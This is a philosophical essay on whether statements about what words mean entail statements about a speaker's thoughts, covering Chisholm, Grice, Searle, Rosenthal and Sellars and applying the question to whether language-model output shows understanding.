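# Whether statements about meaning entail statements about thought, and what that implies for attributing understanding to AI systems

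## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers of language and mind have long disagreed about how meaning and thought are related, including whether the fact that someone's words mean something entails that the speaker thinks something. Suppose a woman looks out of her window and says "It is raining". A language model, which is an AI system trained to continue text and usually to converse and act as well, prints the same words in reply to a question about the weather. In both cases, the words mean that it is raining. Most people would conclude that the woman had a thought about the weather, but they disagree about the model. Anyone who wants to settle that disagreement has to know whether the conclusion about the woman came from the statement about meaning alone, or from other things that everybody takes for granted about people.

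Two American philosophers gave opposing answers in the 1950s. Roderick Chisholm, in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), treated statements about what words refer to as abbreviated statements about what people use those words to refer to. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), held that people could describe meaningful speech without mentioning thoughts. On his account, people posit thoughts later to explain the speech, somewhat as physicists posit molecules to explain the observable behaviour of a gas.

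It does not follow in either case that it is raining. The woman may have mistaken a garden hose for rain, and the model may have no information about the weather. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice used this point to distinguish two uses of the verb "mean". Nobody can say without contradiction, "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." But a passenger can say that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full, and add that the conductor is mistaken and there are seats. Grice called the first use natural and the second, which covers the meaning of words, nonnatural.

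He noticed a further difference between the two. The statement about the bell implies that the conductor meant "or at any rate should have meant" that the bus is full, whereas "those spots meant measles" doesn't imply that anybody meant anything by the spots. The inference about the conductor already goes from a statement about meaning to a statement about a person's mind. The hedge matters because a conductor who rings three times while daydreaming has given the signal for a full bus without meaning anything by it.

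### Intentionality

Meaning and thought are hard to separate because both are about things. A thought about a piano is about a piano, and so is the word "piano". Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the term has no special connection with intending to do something, since an intention is only one of many states with intentionality, alongside beliefs, hopes and fears. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and claimed that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. Chisholm gave the name "Brentano's thesis" to the second half of this claim, that no merely physical phenomenon has intentionality, and illustrated it with pairs of sentences. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are no honest men, but he cannot sit in a tub unless there is a tub. A horse can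 expect oats that never arrive, but it cannot eat them.

Words pose a problem for the thesis because a printed phrase is only ink, yet "The Holy Grail" is about a goblet that may never have existed. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out, is that words, pictures and signposts get their aboutness from the minds of those who produce them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which a thing has only because thinkers use or interpret it in a certain way. Anyone who accepts this reply has already taken a position on how meaning depends on thought, so the reply is not a neutral basis for deciding the question.

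### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

The phrase "what the words mean" can refer to sentence meaning or speaker meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill answers "I have to work". Its sentence meaning in English is that whoever utters it is under some obligation to work. The speaker meaning is what Bill means by uttering it on this occasion, which is that he is not coming. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, also credits Grice with an intermediate item, what the speaker strictly said, which here is that Bill has to work. The contrast between sentence meaning and speaker meaning matters most for the question about thoughts.

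Speaker meaning and sentence meaning can occur separately. When a friend asks a woman how she is feeling, she may pull a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. She means that she feels unwell, but she has not used a sentence. A student of English may read "It is raining" aloud from a textbook on a dry afternoon, just to practise pronunciation. The sentence keeps its meaning, but the student does not mean that it is raining.

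A language model's output has sentence meaning, at least in the sense that it prints English sentences and the rules of English determine what they mean. Grice analysed speaker meaning in terms of intention. Roughly, to mean something by an utterance is to produce it with the intention of bringing about a belief or other response in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. If that is correct, a statement that someone means something is also a statement about that person's state of mind. Grice also held that speaker meaning is more basic than sentence meaning, and that a sentence means what it does because of what people generally intend when they utter it.

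A further question is whose mind is involved. Grice raised a case that resembles a machine's output. When a traffic light turns red, the change means that the traffic is to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by that particular change. He still thought that there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" in the background. So a person might hold that meaning always depends on some thinker, but leave open whether the thing that produced the sign is one.

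### The two statements, M and T

Let S be a speaker or a system, and let p be what S's utterance concerns, such as that it is raining.

M: S's utterance means that p.

T: S has a thought that p.

M is a meaning statement and T is a mental-state statement, one about what someone believes, thinks, wants or intends. M has the ambiguity just described, since it may be about the sentence S produced or about what S meant by it, and anyone who argues from M has to make clear which. A liar who says "It is raining" under a clear sky has the thought that it is raining but does not believe it. If T required belief, M would be true and T false in every lie, and there would be little left to discuss. T is also about S in particular. "Somebody has thoughts in virtue of which these words mean what they do" is a weaker statement, and the traffic light example shows why the difference matters.

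The question is whether M entails T. "Entail" has several senses here, so two people who appear to contradict each other may be using different ones.

### Three claims about M and T

The strongest claim is that M *conceptually* entails T, meaning that reflection on the concepts is enough to show that T follows from M. "Peter is a bachelor" entails "Peter is unmarried" in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* reproduces a pair of sentences from Grice and his colleague P. F. Strawson that can be used to test such claims. "My neighbor's three year old child understands Russell's theory of types" (a piece of advanced logic) is almost certainly false, but it is clear enough what would persuade a doubter. If someone says "My neighbor's three year old child is an adult," however, people conclude that the speaker has given the words a new sense or has said nothing meaningful.

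Those who believe in conceptual entailment think a listener should react to the statement "her words mean that it is raining, though she has no thought of rain" as they would to the adult toddler. Their opponents think it is like the toddler who has mastered logic, which is astonishing and probably never true, but perfectly intelligible. This test is limited because a contradiction can take reflection to notice. If a man has a great-aunt, then one of his grandparents had a sibling, but a person can understand both halves of that sentence without at first seeing the connection. So even if the statement about rain doesn't immediately seem contradictory, there may still be a conceptual entailment.

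A weaker claim, theory-relative entailment, is that M entails T only when combined with a theory. Suppose a child has had a fever for three days. "Fever" means a raised body temperature, so the concept alone does not imply that she has an infection. But suppose her doctor accepts a medical theory that a fever of this length, with her other symptoms, always comes from an infection. The fever, the symptoms and the theory together entail that she has one.

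Such a claim shows little unless the theory has independent support, since with a suitable extra premise any statement can be made to entail any other. The conclusion is also no more secure than the theory, and it follows only in cases where the theory is true. For example, a doctor who knows about infections in children has not yet learned anything about heatstroke, even though it also raises the body's temperature. Sellars described theories in general as "temporary bridges" that stand "until further notice" between sentences about what people observe and sentences about what they posit.

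The remaining claim is that necessarily, if M then T, but that only investigation, not reflection, could show this. For example, gold has the atomic number 79. People mined, traded and tested gold for thousands of years with no notion of an atomic number, so they could not have discovered this fact by reflecting on their concept of gold. Yet according to a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made influential in the 1970s, a metal with a different atomic number would not be gold, however yellow and heavy it was. Philosophers call truths of this kind necessary but empirical.

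The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same idea with an example from astronomy. The ancient Greeks thought that Hesperus, which appears in the evening, and Phosphorus, which appears in the morning, were two stars. Both are the planet Venus. Hesperus could have drifted into another orbit and never appeared in the evening, but it would still have been Hesperus. Since Phosphorus is the same object, Hesperus could not have existed without being Phosphorus. Yet it took astronomy to discover that they are the same object, and the Greeks who denied it were not confused about what the names meant.

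If meaning and thought are related in this way, a person could fully understand M and deny T without being confused, even though M could not be true unless T were. So even a good argument against conceptual entailment would not rule out this relation. The fever case is different, because fevers can occur without infections.

### The converse claim and the causal claim

"M entails T" goes from language to thought. The converse, from thought to language, is that whoever has thoughts must have, or must have had, some words. Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, described two opposite orders of explanation that tend to make people confuse these claims. In the first, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. In the second, people can think about horses only because they use words that refer to horses, perhaps in silent inner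 speech. Chisholm accepted the first and ascribed the second to most philosophers of language of his day.

A case can count against one claim without affecting the other. If Chisholm's horse expects its oats, and expecting is a kind of thinking, then there is thought without language and the converse claim is false. But nothing follows about whether there can be meaningful language without thought. Similarly, Sellars's account allows that people acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak. That would make thinking depend on language, but it would not show that each meaningful utterance requires a thought.

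People also confuse entailment with causation. Because thoughts ordinarily cause human speech, they may infer that statements about what speech means must be statements about thoughts. Calling a man's shoulders "sunburned" entails that the sun caused their condition, so a doctor who learned that a heat lamp was responsible would withdraw the word. Calling them "red" doesn't entail any particular cause, and it still wouldn't if the sun had caused every case of red shoulders in history. Someone can therefore agree that thoughts have caused all meaningful speech so far and still hold that "means", like "red", entails nothing about the cause.

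Sellars held that spoken utterances are the last stage of a process that begins with thoughts, but he denied that to say what an utterance means is to analyse it in terms of those thoughts. He did allow that when an English speaker says that "Es regnet" means it is raining, the statement implies, in a relaxed sense of "imply", that the causes and effects of "Es regnet" among Germans parallel those of "It is raining" among English speakers. The statement could not serve its purpose without that implication. But he insisted that it is not "definitional shorthand" for a statement about causes and effects.

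### What outputs could prove

These distinctions determine how much an observer may conclude from a language model's output. If M conceptually entails T, then granting that the model means something by "It is raining" also grants it a thought. Anyone who doubts the thought must therefore doubt the meaning, so the observer cannot establish the meaning first and use it as independent evidence for the thought. If the step from M to T requires a theory, the observer can settle the meaning first, but must then ask whether a theory devised to explain human speech is also true of a system with a very different history. If the connection is necessary but empirical, reading more of the output may not be enough, and someone will have to examine what produces it, as chemists had to examine gold. If there is no entailment of any of these kinds, meaningful output could still be evidence of thought, as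 smoke is evidence of fire. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often one occurs without the other.

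## The view that meaning statements entail statements about thoughts and intentions

Chisholm's case for entailment begins with a peculiarity of the sentences people use to describe minds. In *Perceiving* (1957), he gave three marks for recognising such sentences. He then pointed out that sentences about what words refer to have the same peculiarity, and he thought this was because they too are about people's minds.

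### Chisholm's three marks

One mark is that the sentence uses a name or description without implying whether the thing named or described exists. Neither "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" nor its denial, "Parsifal did not seek the Holy Grail", implies that there is a Holy Grail or that there isn't. "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks the mark, since it implies that there is a tub.

A sentence that contains a whole clause has another mark if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or false. "James believes there are tigers in India" has this mark. "He succeeded in visiting India" lacks it, because it implies that he visited India. "He is able to visit India" also lacks it, because although being able to visit doesn't imply that he does, being unable to visit implies that he doesn't.

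The last mark is that replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing may not preserve a statement's truth. Most Americans knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president. It does not follow that they knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. The replacement does preserve truth in statements of ordinary physical fact. If Eisenhower was born in Texas, then the man who would succeed Truman was born in Texas.

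Chisholm used these marks to restate Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. On this version, people never need sentences with the marks to describe what is merely physical, because they can replace any they do use. For example, they can replace "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" with the statement that anyone who presses the right keys will get a slip marked "12". Descriptions of belief, desire and perception resist such replacement. As Chisholm had noted in 1952, a psychologist can avoid saying that a dog expects food by saying that it has an "F-expectancy". But if asked what that means, the psychologist can probably only answer that a dog has one when it expects food.

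Sentences about words also have the marks. "In German, 'Einhorn' refers to unicorns" implies neither that there are unicorns nor that there aren't, and the same is true of its denial. Yet the word "Einhorn" is only a physical thing, a noise or a row of letters. Chisholm concluded that the sentence leaves something out, and that it would be less misleading to say that German-speaking people use "Einhorn" in order to refer to unicorns. Since the fuller sentence mentions people and their purpose, its resemblance to a sentence about minds is not surprising. He quoted the philosopher John Hospers, who compared the meaning of a sentence to the light of the moon, which comes from the sun.

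Critics have attacked the marks themselves. Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, objects that using the marks for names and clauses confuses intentionality, which belongs to minds, with intensionality (spelled with an "s"), a logical feature of sentences. Some sentences with this feature have nothing to do with minds. Neither "It is probable that it will rain" nor its denial settles whether it will rain, so the sentence has the mark for clauses. Chisholm himself listed such sentences as a complication in 1952, along with comparisons such as "This lizard is smaller than a dragon". *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* adds that some of Chisholm's definitions count a sentence as intentional but not its negation. Under the 1952 wording, for example, "Diogenes is not sitting in a tub" would seem to count as intentional, although it is no more about a mind than "Diogenes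 is sitting in a tub". Chisholm later tested names and clauses in the denial too, so that example no longer qualifies.

Even perfect marks would have shown only that meaning statements resemble mental-state statements, and statements can resemble each other without either entailing the other. Chisholm also needed a reason to think that nobody can explain what a sign means without mentioning beliefs or other mental states, and he had offered one in 1952.

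### Why theories of signs bring back belief

Behaviourist psychologists of the period hoped to explain signs by their effects on an organism. Chisholm held that they could not define a sign as whatever causes someone to believe, expect or think of something, since those are the terms at issue. Nor could they say that a sign makes an organism "ready for" something or makes it "behave appropriately". These terms also have the marks of intentionality, even though they sound like descriptions of behaviour. For example, a man can be ready for a visitor who never comes.

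On one theory, a sign is a substitute for the thing it signifies. A bell is a sign of food to a dog because it affects the dog in a similar way to food. Chisholm asked how similar the effects have to be. If the bell needs only some of the effects of food, then everything is a sign of everything else, since all stimuli cause some nerve activity. If it needs all the effects of food, then it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it. If it needs effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

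Chisholm found a second theory more promising, in which a sign prepares the organism for what follows. The bell puts the dog into a state that will lead to a feeling of "quite so" if food arrives and to surprise if it doesn't. He thought physiologists might be able to describe this state without mental terms. If they could, some signs would involve no intentionality, and he allowed that this might be true for human infants as well as dogs.

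His doubts were about adults. Suppose a man hears some words and takes them as a sign that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. According to the theory, he will have the "quite so" feeling if she is there and be surprised if she is not. But he'll feel neither if he stays away from the station, so the theorist has to add "provided he goes to the station". He may still feel neither if he goes there briefly, with no interest in his aunt, so the theorist adds "provided he looks for her". "Looks for" is a mental term, and adding it still doesn't complete the definition. The man may meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, or take a stranger for his aunt. He may also go to the bus terminal, believing it is the railway station. For each of these cases, the theorist needs another proviso about what the man perceives or believes.

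Chisholm's 1952 argument puts the burden of proof on his opponents, but it does not show that the idea of meaning without thought is contradictory. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had suggested that ordinary signs might turn out to be built up from simple cases like the dog and the bell. Chisholm replied that this was a project the science of signs had not yet carried out, and that until someone did, the presumption lay with Brentano.

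In 1957 he applied the same method to the meaning of individual words. The logician Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that the meaning of "Hund" for a German speaker, Karl, is the condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to call it "Hund". Suppose Karl sees a fox, takes it for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox meets the condition, so Karl's word "Hund" applies to foxes. It would be more natural to say Karl has made a mistake.

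A defender might answer that things must meet the condition *more often than not* for Karl to be willing to use the word. Chisholm replied that the fox Karl took for a dog might be the only one he has ever met. Karl would then never have been willing to call a fox "Fuchs", and the amended definition would imply that his word "Fuchs" doesn't apply to foxes. Saying that Karl calls a thing "Hund" when he *believes* that it meets the condition would avoid this problem, but it would put a mental term into the definition. Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

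The difficulty with Karl is serious because any account of meaning has to distinguish between using a word wrongly and using it with a different meaning. It counts against definitions that rely on what a speaker is disposed to say in the presence of an object. But even if every such definition fails, it follows only that meaning statements are not about stimuli and responses. They might instead be about the rules that govern a practice, for example. "Checkmate" cannot be defined in terms of the movements of pieces of wood, but nobody infers from this that it refers to a state of mind. Chisholm's argument therefore leaves open an account like Sellars's, which uses neither mental terms nor definitions by stimulus.

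### Thought as the source of intentionality

Feigl, Scriven and Maxwell (1958), in *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem*, printed letters in which Chisholm and Sellars argued the matter out. Chisholm summed up his position there in a short list of propositions, which in paraphrase are these:

1. Thoughts are about things.
2. Words and sentences are also about things.
3. Nothing else is.
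4. Thoughts would be about things even if there were no language.
5. If there were no thoughts, words and sentences would not be about anything.
6. Thoughts are therefore the source of intentionality, and without them nothing would have it.

He conceded that people without a language would have much cruder thoughts. To support the claim about words, he imagined a world without people in which the mark "Hund" somehow appeared, and said it would not mean dog.

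Many of Chisholm's opponents accept the modest claim that thinking comes before meaningful speech and can occur without it, but they disagree with him about what follows from it. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, defends Sellars against Chisholm, yet he accepts this claim and finds it in Sellars too.

The list does not establish "M entails T", for two reasons. First, its propositions are about what depends on what in reality, and such dependence need not be a conceptual entailment. Being gold depends on having a certain atomic number, for example, but the concept of gold does not entail that number. Second, the propositions do not mention the speaker. In Chisholm's example there are no thinkers anywhere, but suppose the wind scratched "Hund" into a beach in Germany this afternoon. No thought would have produced the mark, though many people's thoughts would have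 given the word its use. Someone who accepts every proposition on the list could still say that the mark means dog.

By 1984 Chisholm was calling his position the principle of the primacy of the intentional, and he had worked out definitions to support it. They rest on three undefined notions: attributing a property to something, considering something as having a property, and endeavouring to bring something about. His other terms, such as "causes" and "makes an utterance", apply to physical events. If he could define reference in these terms, he would not need to assume that any word, spoken or silent, already had a meaning.

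Chisholm first had to explain how a thought can be about a particular thing without the help of a word. He answered that people do it by attributing properties to themselves. Suppose a woman believes that the person across the street is married. She attributes to herself the property of living opposite just one person, who is married. If exactly one person does live there, her belief is about that person. She doesn't need to know the person's name, and Chisholm saw no need to suppose that she has a sentence in her head. In perception, the thing is related to her by how it appears to her. If she believes that something she sees is green, she attributes to herself the property of having just one thing appear to her in a certain way, and of that thing being green.

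Chisholm next explained what it is to convey a thought, which takes more than causing one. A man who injects his neighbour with a drug that makes her paranoid may cause her to think that a Mr Jones is persecuting her, but he has not conveyed this to her. A man who puts on a chef's hat and apron so that his neighbour will take him for a cook hasn't conveyed anything either. Chisholm then changed the story so that the neighbour asks the man what his profession is, and he answers that he is not allowed to tell her but will come the next day in his professional clothes. When he turns up in the hat and apron, he does convey that he is a cook, because she now realises that he wanted her to believe it.

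From such cases he drew a definition. A speaker makes an utterance to convey to a hearer the thought that a certain thing has a certain property when:

- the speaker intends to make the hearer believe that the speaker thinks of the thing as having the property;
- the speaker does this in order to make the hearer think of the thing in that way; and
- the speaker believes that, if this works, it will work by making the hearer believe that the speaker intended it.

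A German farmer's use of the word "Pferd" illustrates this scheme. He and his neighbour see a dark shape at the far end of a field, and he says "Das ist ein Pferd" ("That is a horse"). He wants his neighbour to believe that he, the farmer, thinks of the shape as a horse, so that the neighbour will think of it as a horse too. He expects to succeed by making this intention plain. He uses "das" to direct the neighbour's thought to the animal, or in Chisholm's terms, to designate it. He uses "Pferd" to make being a horse the content of the thought, and that property is the sense in which he uses the word. Every relation between the words and the horse depends on something the farmer thinks or intends.

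Chisholm accepted that the farmer's words also cause the neighbour to think of a horse, and that scientists could investigate how. But he said this would explain how words produce thoughts, not what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. His own definitions don't explain that either, since he took attribution as basic. A critic who wants to know how anything can be about anything will find that Chisholm explains this for language by appeal to thought, but leaves it unexplained for thought.

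If Chisholm's definitions are correct, the entailment follows at once, because to use a word to designate something just is to have certain purposes. But he said that the only way to choose between explaining language through thought and explaining thought through language is to see which gives the simpler conceptual scheme, which is how people choose between theories. He did not say that reflecting on the word "designate" is enough to show that his definitions are correct. His 1984 position is therefore more modest than the claim that it is contradictory to say "her words mean that it is raining, but she has no thought of rain."

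### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

Chisholm's last condition, that the speaker expects to succeed by revealing what he intends, is close to one that Grice had proposed in 1957. Grice's target was speaker meaning, and his definition has three clauses. Someone means something by an utterance if he or she produces it intending:

1. that an audience should respond in a certain way, for instance by coming to believe something;
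2. that the audience should recognise this intention; and
3. that the audience should respond in that way at least partly because they recognise it.

Suppose a man is about to leave the house without an umbrella, and his wife says "It is raining". She intends him to believe that it is raining, which satisfies the first clause, and to recognise that she intends this, which satisfies the second. Since he can't see the street from the hall, she expects him to believe it because he recognises her intention and trusts her not to have it unless it were raining. All three clauses hold, so by speaking she means that it is raining.

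The second and third clauses exclude other ways of getting him to believe it. If she leaves a wet umbrella where he will find it and hopes he won't suspect her, she intends him to believe that it is raining, but she doesn't mean that it is raining by anything she does. If she opens the door in front of him so that he sees the rain, she may well intend him to notice what she's doing, but he would believe it anyway because he can see it. Grice's example of this was Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter. Herod openly wants her to know that John is dead, but she can know it without working out what he wants, and Grice was unwilling to say that Herod meant anything by it in the relevant sense.

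On this definition, statements about what a speaker means directly entail statements about the speaker's mind. "She meant that it was raining" is defined as a statement about her intentions, so it entails that statement just as "bachelor" entails "unmarried". She must also entertain the thought that it is raining, because nobody can intend a person to believe this without having it in mind, but she need not believe it herself. The definition requires a good deal of thinking about other people, since the speaker must have intentions about what someone else will believe and about that person's reasons for believing it.

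In 1968 Grice revised his account of the response a speaker aims at. As Rosenthal reports the revision, a person who tells someone something intends at least that the hearer think the speaker believes it, and a person who gives an order intends at least that the hearer form an intention to obey. This helps with the case of a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815. She can't be trying to make the examiner believe it, since she knows the examiner already does, but she does want the examiner to think that she believes it. The revision changes which intentions follow from speaker meaning but does not weaken the entailment.

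### From speakers to sentences

None of this applies directly to sentence meaning, which Grice explained in a second stage. Roughly, a sentence means in a community that it is raining if enough members have the practice of uttering it when they intend an audience to think that they, the speakers, believe it is raining, and if each of these members keeps up the practice partly because others do. In *The Theory of Meaning*, Dale takes the similar view that an expression can mean something among a group of people only if certain facts hold about their psychological states.

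The second stage has its own problem, because people have never uttered most English sentences and so can't have a practice of uttering them. In 1968 Grice tried to derive the meanings of sentences from practices for using individual words and combining them. If this works, even a sentence nobody has ever used gets its meaning from what speakers do with its parts.

If Grice is right, the statement "'Es regnet' means in German that it is raining" entails that many German speakers have, or have had, intentions of a certain kind. It entails nothing about the person or thing that produced the sentence on a given occasion, which may have been a student practising pronunciation. Anyone who argues from the meaning of the words to a thought in their producer needs the extra premise that the producer meant something by them, and that premise already includes the conclusion.

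### Searle on the direction of analysis

John Searle, now better known for arguing that computers do not understand language, explicitly gave mind priority over language in *Intentionality* (1983). He observed that a man can believe it is raining without doing anything, but to mean that it is raining he must do something, such as speak or wave, and have a further mental state that makes the noise or movement a statement about the rain. Searle concluded that philosophers must analyse language through the intentionality of mind. In a passage that Rosenthal quotes, he required speaker meaning to be "entirely definable" in terms of non-linguistic kinds of intentionality.

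Searle knew that teachers often explain belief by starting with a statement and its truth conditions, because this is easier than starting with the belief itself. He regarded this order as a convenience of teaching that has no bearing on the correct analysis, which explains statements in terms of beliefs.

Rosenthal replies that Searle confuses two kinds of priority. Thoughts come first in the order of being, because speech depends on them. It doesn't follow that they come first in the order of knowing, which concerns what people must grasp before they can understand something else. The measles virus causes the rash, but doctors recognised measles by its rash long before anyone knew about the virus, and they could say what a measles rash was without referring to the virus. If thoughts are related to speech as the virus is to the rash, Searle is right that believing can exist on its own, but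 this doesn't support his claim about analysis.

The reply shows a gap in Searle's argument, but not that his conclusion is false. "Means" may be like "sunburned", which specifies a cause, or like "red", which doesn't. Finding out which requires testing proposed definitions of speaker meaning against counterexamples. Grice's definition has been tested the most thoroughly.

### Too few intentions

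Philosophers have argued, against Grice's definition, that people can have the three intentions without meaning anything and can mean something without having the intentions. In 1964 Strawson described someone who has the intentions but doesn't mean anything. Suppose a man wants his friend to believe that a house has rats so that she won't buy it. He lets a rat loose in the kitchen, knowing that she is watching through the window, but she doesn't know that he knows. He expects her to reason that he is trying to make her think the house has rats, and that he wouldn't do this to a friend unless it had them.

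All of Grice's clauses hold. The man intends her to believe that there are rats, he intends her to recognise that intention, and he expects the recognition to be her reason for believing it. But it would be odd to say that he *meant* that the house has rats, or that he told her so, because she is supposed to think that she has caught him doing something he wanted to hide.

Strawson added a clause requiring the speaker to intend the audience to recognise the second intention too. The man with the rat doesn't satisfy it, because he wants his friend to believe he doesn't know she is watching. Others, notably Stephen Schiffer, then constructed more elaborate deceptions in which the speaker satisfies this clause but hides a higher-level intention, which seemed to require a fifth clause and then a sixth. Grice suggested ending the series by requiring that the speaker not intend to deceive the audience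 about how the speaker expects them to reach their response.

Such cases are evidence that Grice's three intentions are not sufficient for speaker meaning, but the entailment from meaning to mind requires only that they be necessary. Each repair adds something about what the speaker intends, so if the repairs are right, speaker meaning entails more about the speaker's mind than Grice originally thought. A case in which a person means something without having the intentions would challenge the entailment.

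### Speech without an audience

Rosenthal claims that people can mean something by what they say outside any communicative context, and that their speech would still have speaker meaning if Grice's intricate intentions went wrong. For example, suppose a woman alone in her kitchen looks outside and says "It's raining". She means that it is raining, even though she isn't trying to get anybody to believe anything.

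The claim that intentions go wrong is ambiguous. If it means that they fail, it doesn't count against Grice's account, which requires a speaker to have certain intentions but not to succeed in them. A man who shouts a warning to someone who turns out to be deaf has still meant something by it. If it means that speakers often don't form such complicated intentions, it is a real objection. But a Gricean can answer that people have many intentions they never spell out to themselves, such as a driver's intention to let a pedestrian see that he has seen her.

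The woman in the kitchen is harder to explain. Grice thought that in such cases the speaker may intend the utterance to be one that would have the right effect on a suitable audience if there were one. This suits a diary or a rehearsal, but it seems forced for a muttered remark about the weather. Searle's approach handles her case better. He separated the intention to represent something from the intention to communicate it, and held that a person can have the first without the second. The woman intends her words to represent the weather without intending to communicate this to anyone.

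This reply drops Grice's requirement that speaker meaning involve an audience, but it keeps the entailment from speaker meaning to mental states, because intending one's words to represent the weather is also a mental state. Rosenthal's own account of the case keeps the entailment too. He holds that the woman's remark has speaker meaning because it expresses her thought that it is raining. He agrees with Grice that a mental state gives speech its meaning, but disagrees about which one.

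### Lying

Rosenthal's other main objection to Grice concerns lies. Suppose a man says "It is raining" under a clear sky to keep his brother indoors. He intends his brother to believe that it is raining, or at least to think that he believes it, and he intends to bring this about in the usual way. So on Grice's account he means exactly what a sincere speaker would mean. Rosenthal disagrees, because he thinks a speech act gets its speaker meaning from the thought it expresses, and the liar has no belief or thought that matches his words. He concludes that the liar doesn't mean anything by his lie and only pretends to express a thought, somewhat like an actor playing a person who has it. Rosenthal holds that Grice has confused what someone means by a speech act with what he hopes to achieve by it.

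Ordinary speech gives Rosenthal some support, since people say "You didn't mean it" when they discover that a compliment or an apology was insincere, but to *mean it* is to be sincere, whereas to *mean that* it is raining is to have a certain message. When the brother finds out, he may complain, "You told me it was raining, and you knew it wasn't." If he had been unsure of the words, he could have asked, "Do you mean that it's raining now, or that it will be?" The liar would have an answer, which would be another lie. If the liar meant nothing, it is hard to see what the question was about or what made his statement a lie about the rain.

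Actors are a poor model for the liar, who invites his brother to rely on him and whose lie works only if his brother accepts. An actor who says "It is raining" on a dry stage doesn't invite the audience to rely on him for information about the weather, and nobody accuses him of deception.

Rosenthal also overstates the case when he says that a communicative-intention view cannot distinguish sincere from insincere speech. Speaker meaning alone doesn't distinguish them, but the view can also appeal to what the speaker believes. On Grice's revised definition, a speaker who means that it is raining intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it is raining, and the speaker is sincere if he does believe it. This describes lying rather well, since it explains how a liar can deceive the hearer about his beliefs even if it is in fact raining. The claim that the liar has no matching thought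 is true only if "thought" means belief.

The conclusion also fits awkwardly with Rosenthal's view, following Sellars, that people can identify the speaker meaning of an utterance by its relations to other speech, to behaviour and to the surroundings, without knowing anything about the speaker's thoughts. Yet a good lie may look just like a sincere statement to an observer. If people have to know what a speaker thinks before they can tell whether his words have speaker meaning, they cannot settle the meaning first and infer the thought from it. Rosenthal could answer that a liar's other behaviour reveals the lie over time, for instance when he goes out without a coat. Lies would then be detectable in principle from behaviour alone, but nobody could be sure what a speaker means, or whether he means anything, until they had seen enough of what else he does.

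The Gricean account therefore handles lies better than its rival. It has more trouble explaining where people get the concept of a thought, a question Rosenthal raises. If people can understand what speakers mean only by thinking about the speakers' intentions, they must have the concept of an intention before they can understand speech. Rosenthal suspects that Griceans tacitly rely on consciousness to supply this concept, as if people could learn what a thought is by looking into their own minds. He doubts that this is possible, because to notice that one is thinking about rain, one must already be able to classify a state as a thought and as being about rain.

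A Gricean can decline to answer, because a definition of speaker meaning is not a theory of how children learn. This is fair, since someone can define a circle correctly without knowing how children come to recognise circles. But the reply raises a problem for anyone who wants the entailment to be conceptual. If children, or a whole community, could understand what speakers mean before they had any concept of an intention, then Grice's clauses would not analyse the concept those people were using. At most, the clauses would describe the states of mind that in fact underlie the speech they understood.

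## Sellars's view that meaning can be described without mentioning thoughts

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars imagined people who can say what each other's words mean but have no concept of a thought or an intention. If statements about meaning were really statements about thoughts, such people could not exist. He therefore needed another account of what a person does in saying, for example, "'Und' (in German) means and". He later analyzed that sentence almost word by word in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974).

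### Classifying a word by its role

Sellars denied that a person who says what a word means is describing a relation between the word and something else. "'Und' means and" has the same surface grammar as "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which relates one place to another, and this similarity can suggest that "und" is also related to something. For "'Rot' means red", the obvious candidate is the colour. But a person who looks at a cat and a dog sees nothing that "and" could stand for. Some philosophers have proposed an abstract object, Conjunction, and others might look for an act of joining in the speaker's mind. Sellars thought this search was a mistake. He agreed that "rot" could not mean red unless Germans associated it with red things, but he denied that a person who says what "rot" means is describing that association.

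Sellars's analysis of "'Und' means and" starts with its subject. He compared the sentence with "The lion is tawny", which says that lions are tawny and isn't about an additional lion. In the same way, "'Und' means and" is about the many "und"s that Germans speak and write, although "'und'" looks like the name of a single word that exists over and above them. A careful speaker could say "'Und's (in German) mean and".

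The last word is odder, because "and" normally joins two things and here it joins nothing. Putting it in quotation marks, as in "'Und' means 'and'", changes what a hearer learns. Someone who speaks only Korean could learn that "und" and "and" have the same meaning without knowing what that meaning is. "'Und' means and" gives the meaning, but only to people who can already use "and". The speaker presents a word they know how to use, much as a tailor holds up a scrap of silk to show what the lining will be like.

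Sellars invented dot quotes to mark this way of using a word. Dots turn the word into a common noun, like "lion" or "queen". An •and• is any expression, in any language, that does the job "and" does in English. The analysed sentence is:

'Und's (in German) are •and•s.

"Means" has become a special form of "are", so the speaker is classifying "und"s and not relating them to anything. Similarly, a chess player who picks up a piece from an unfamiliar set and says "This is a queen" is saying how the piece moves and captures, whatever its shape. She isn't talking about the thoughts of the person who carved it. Sellars treated apparent names of abstract objects the same way. On his account, "'Dreieckig' stands for triangularity" is another way of saying that "dreieckig"s are •triangular•s.

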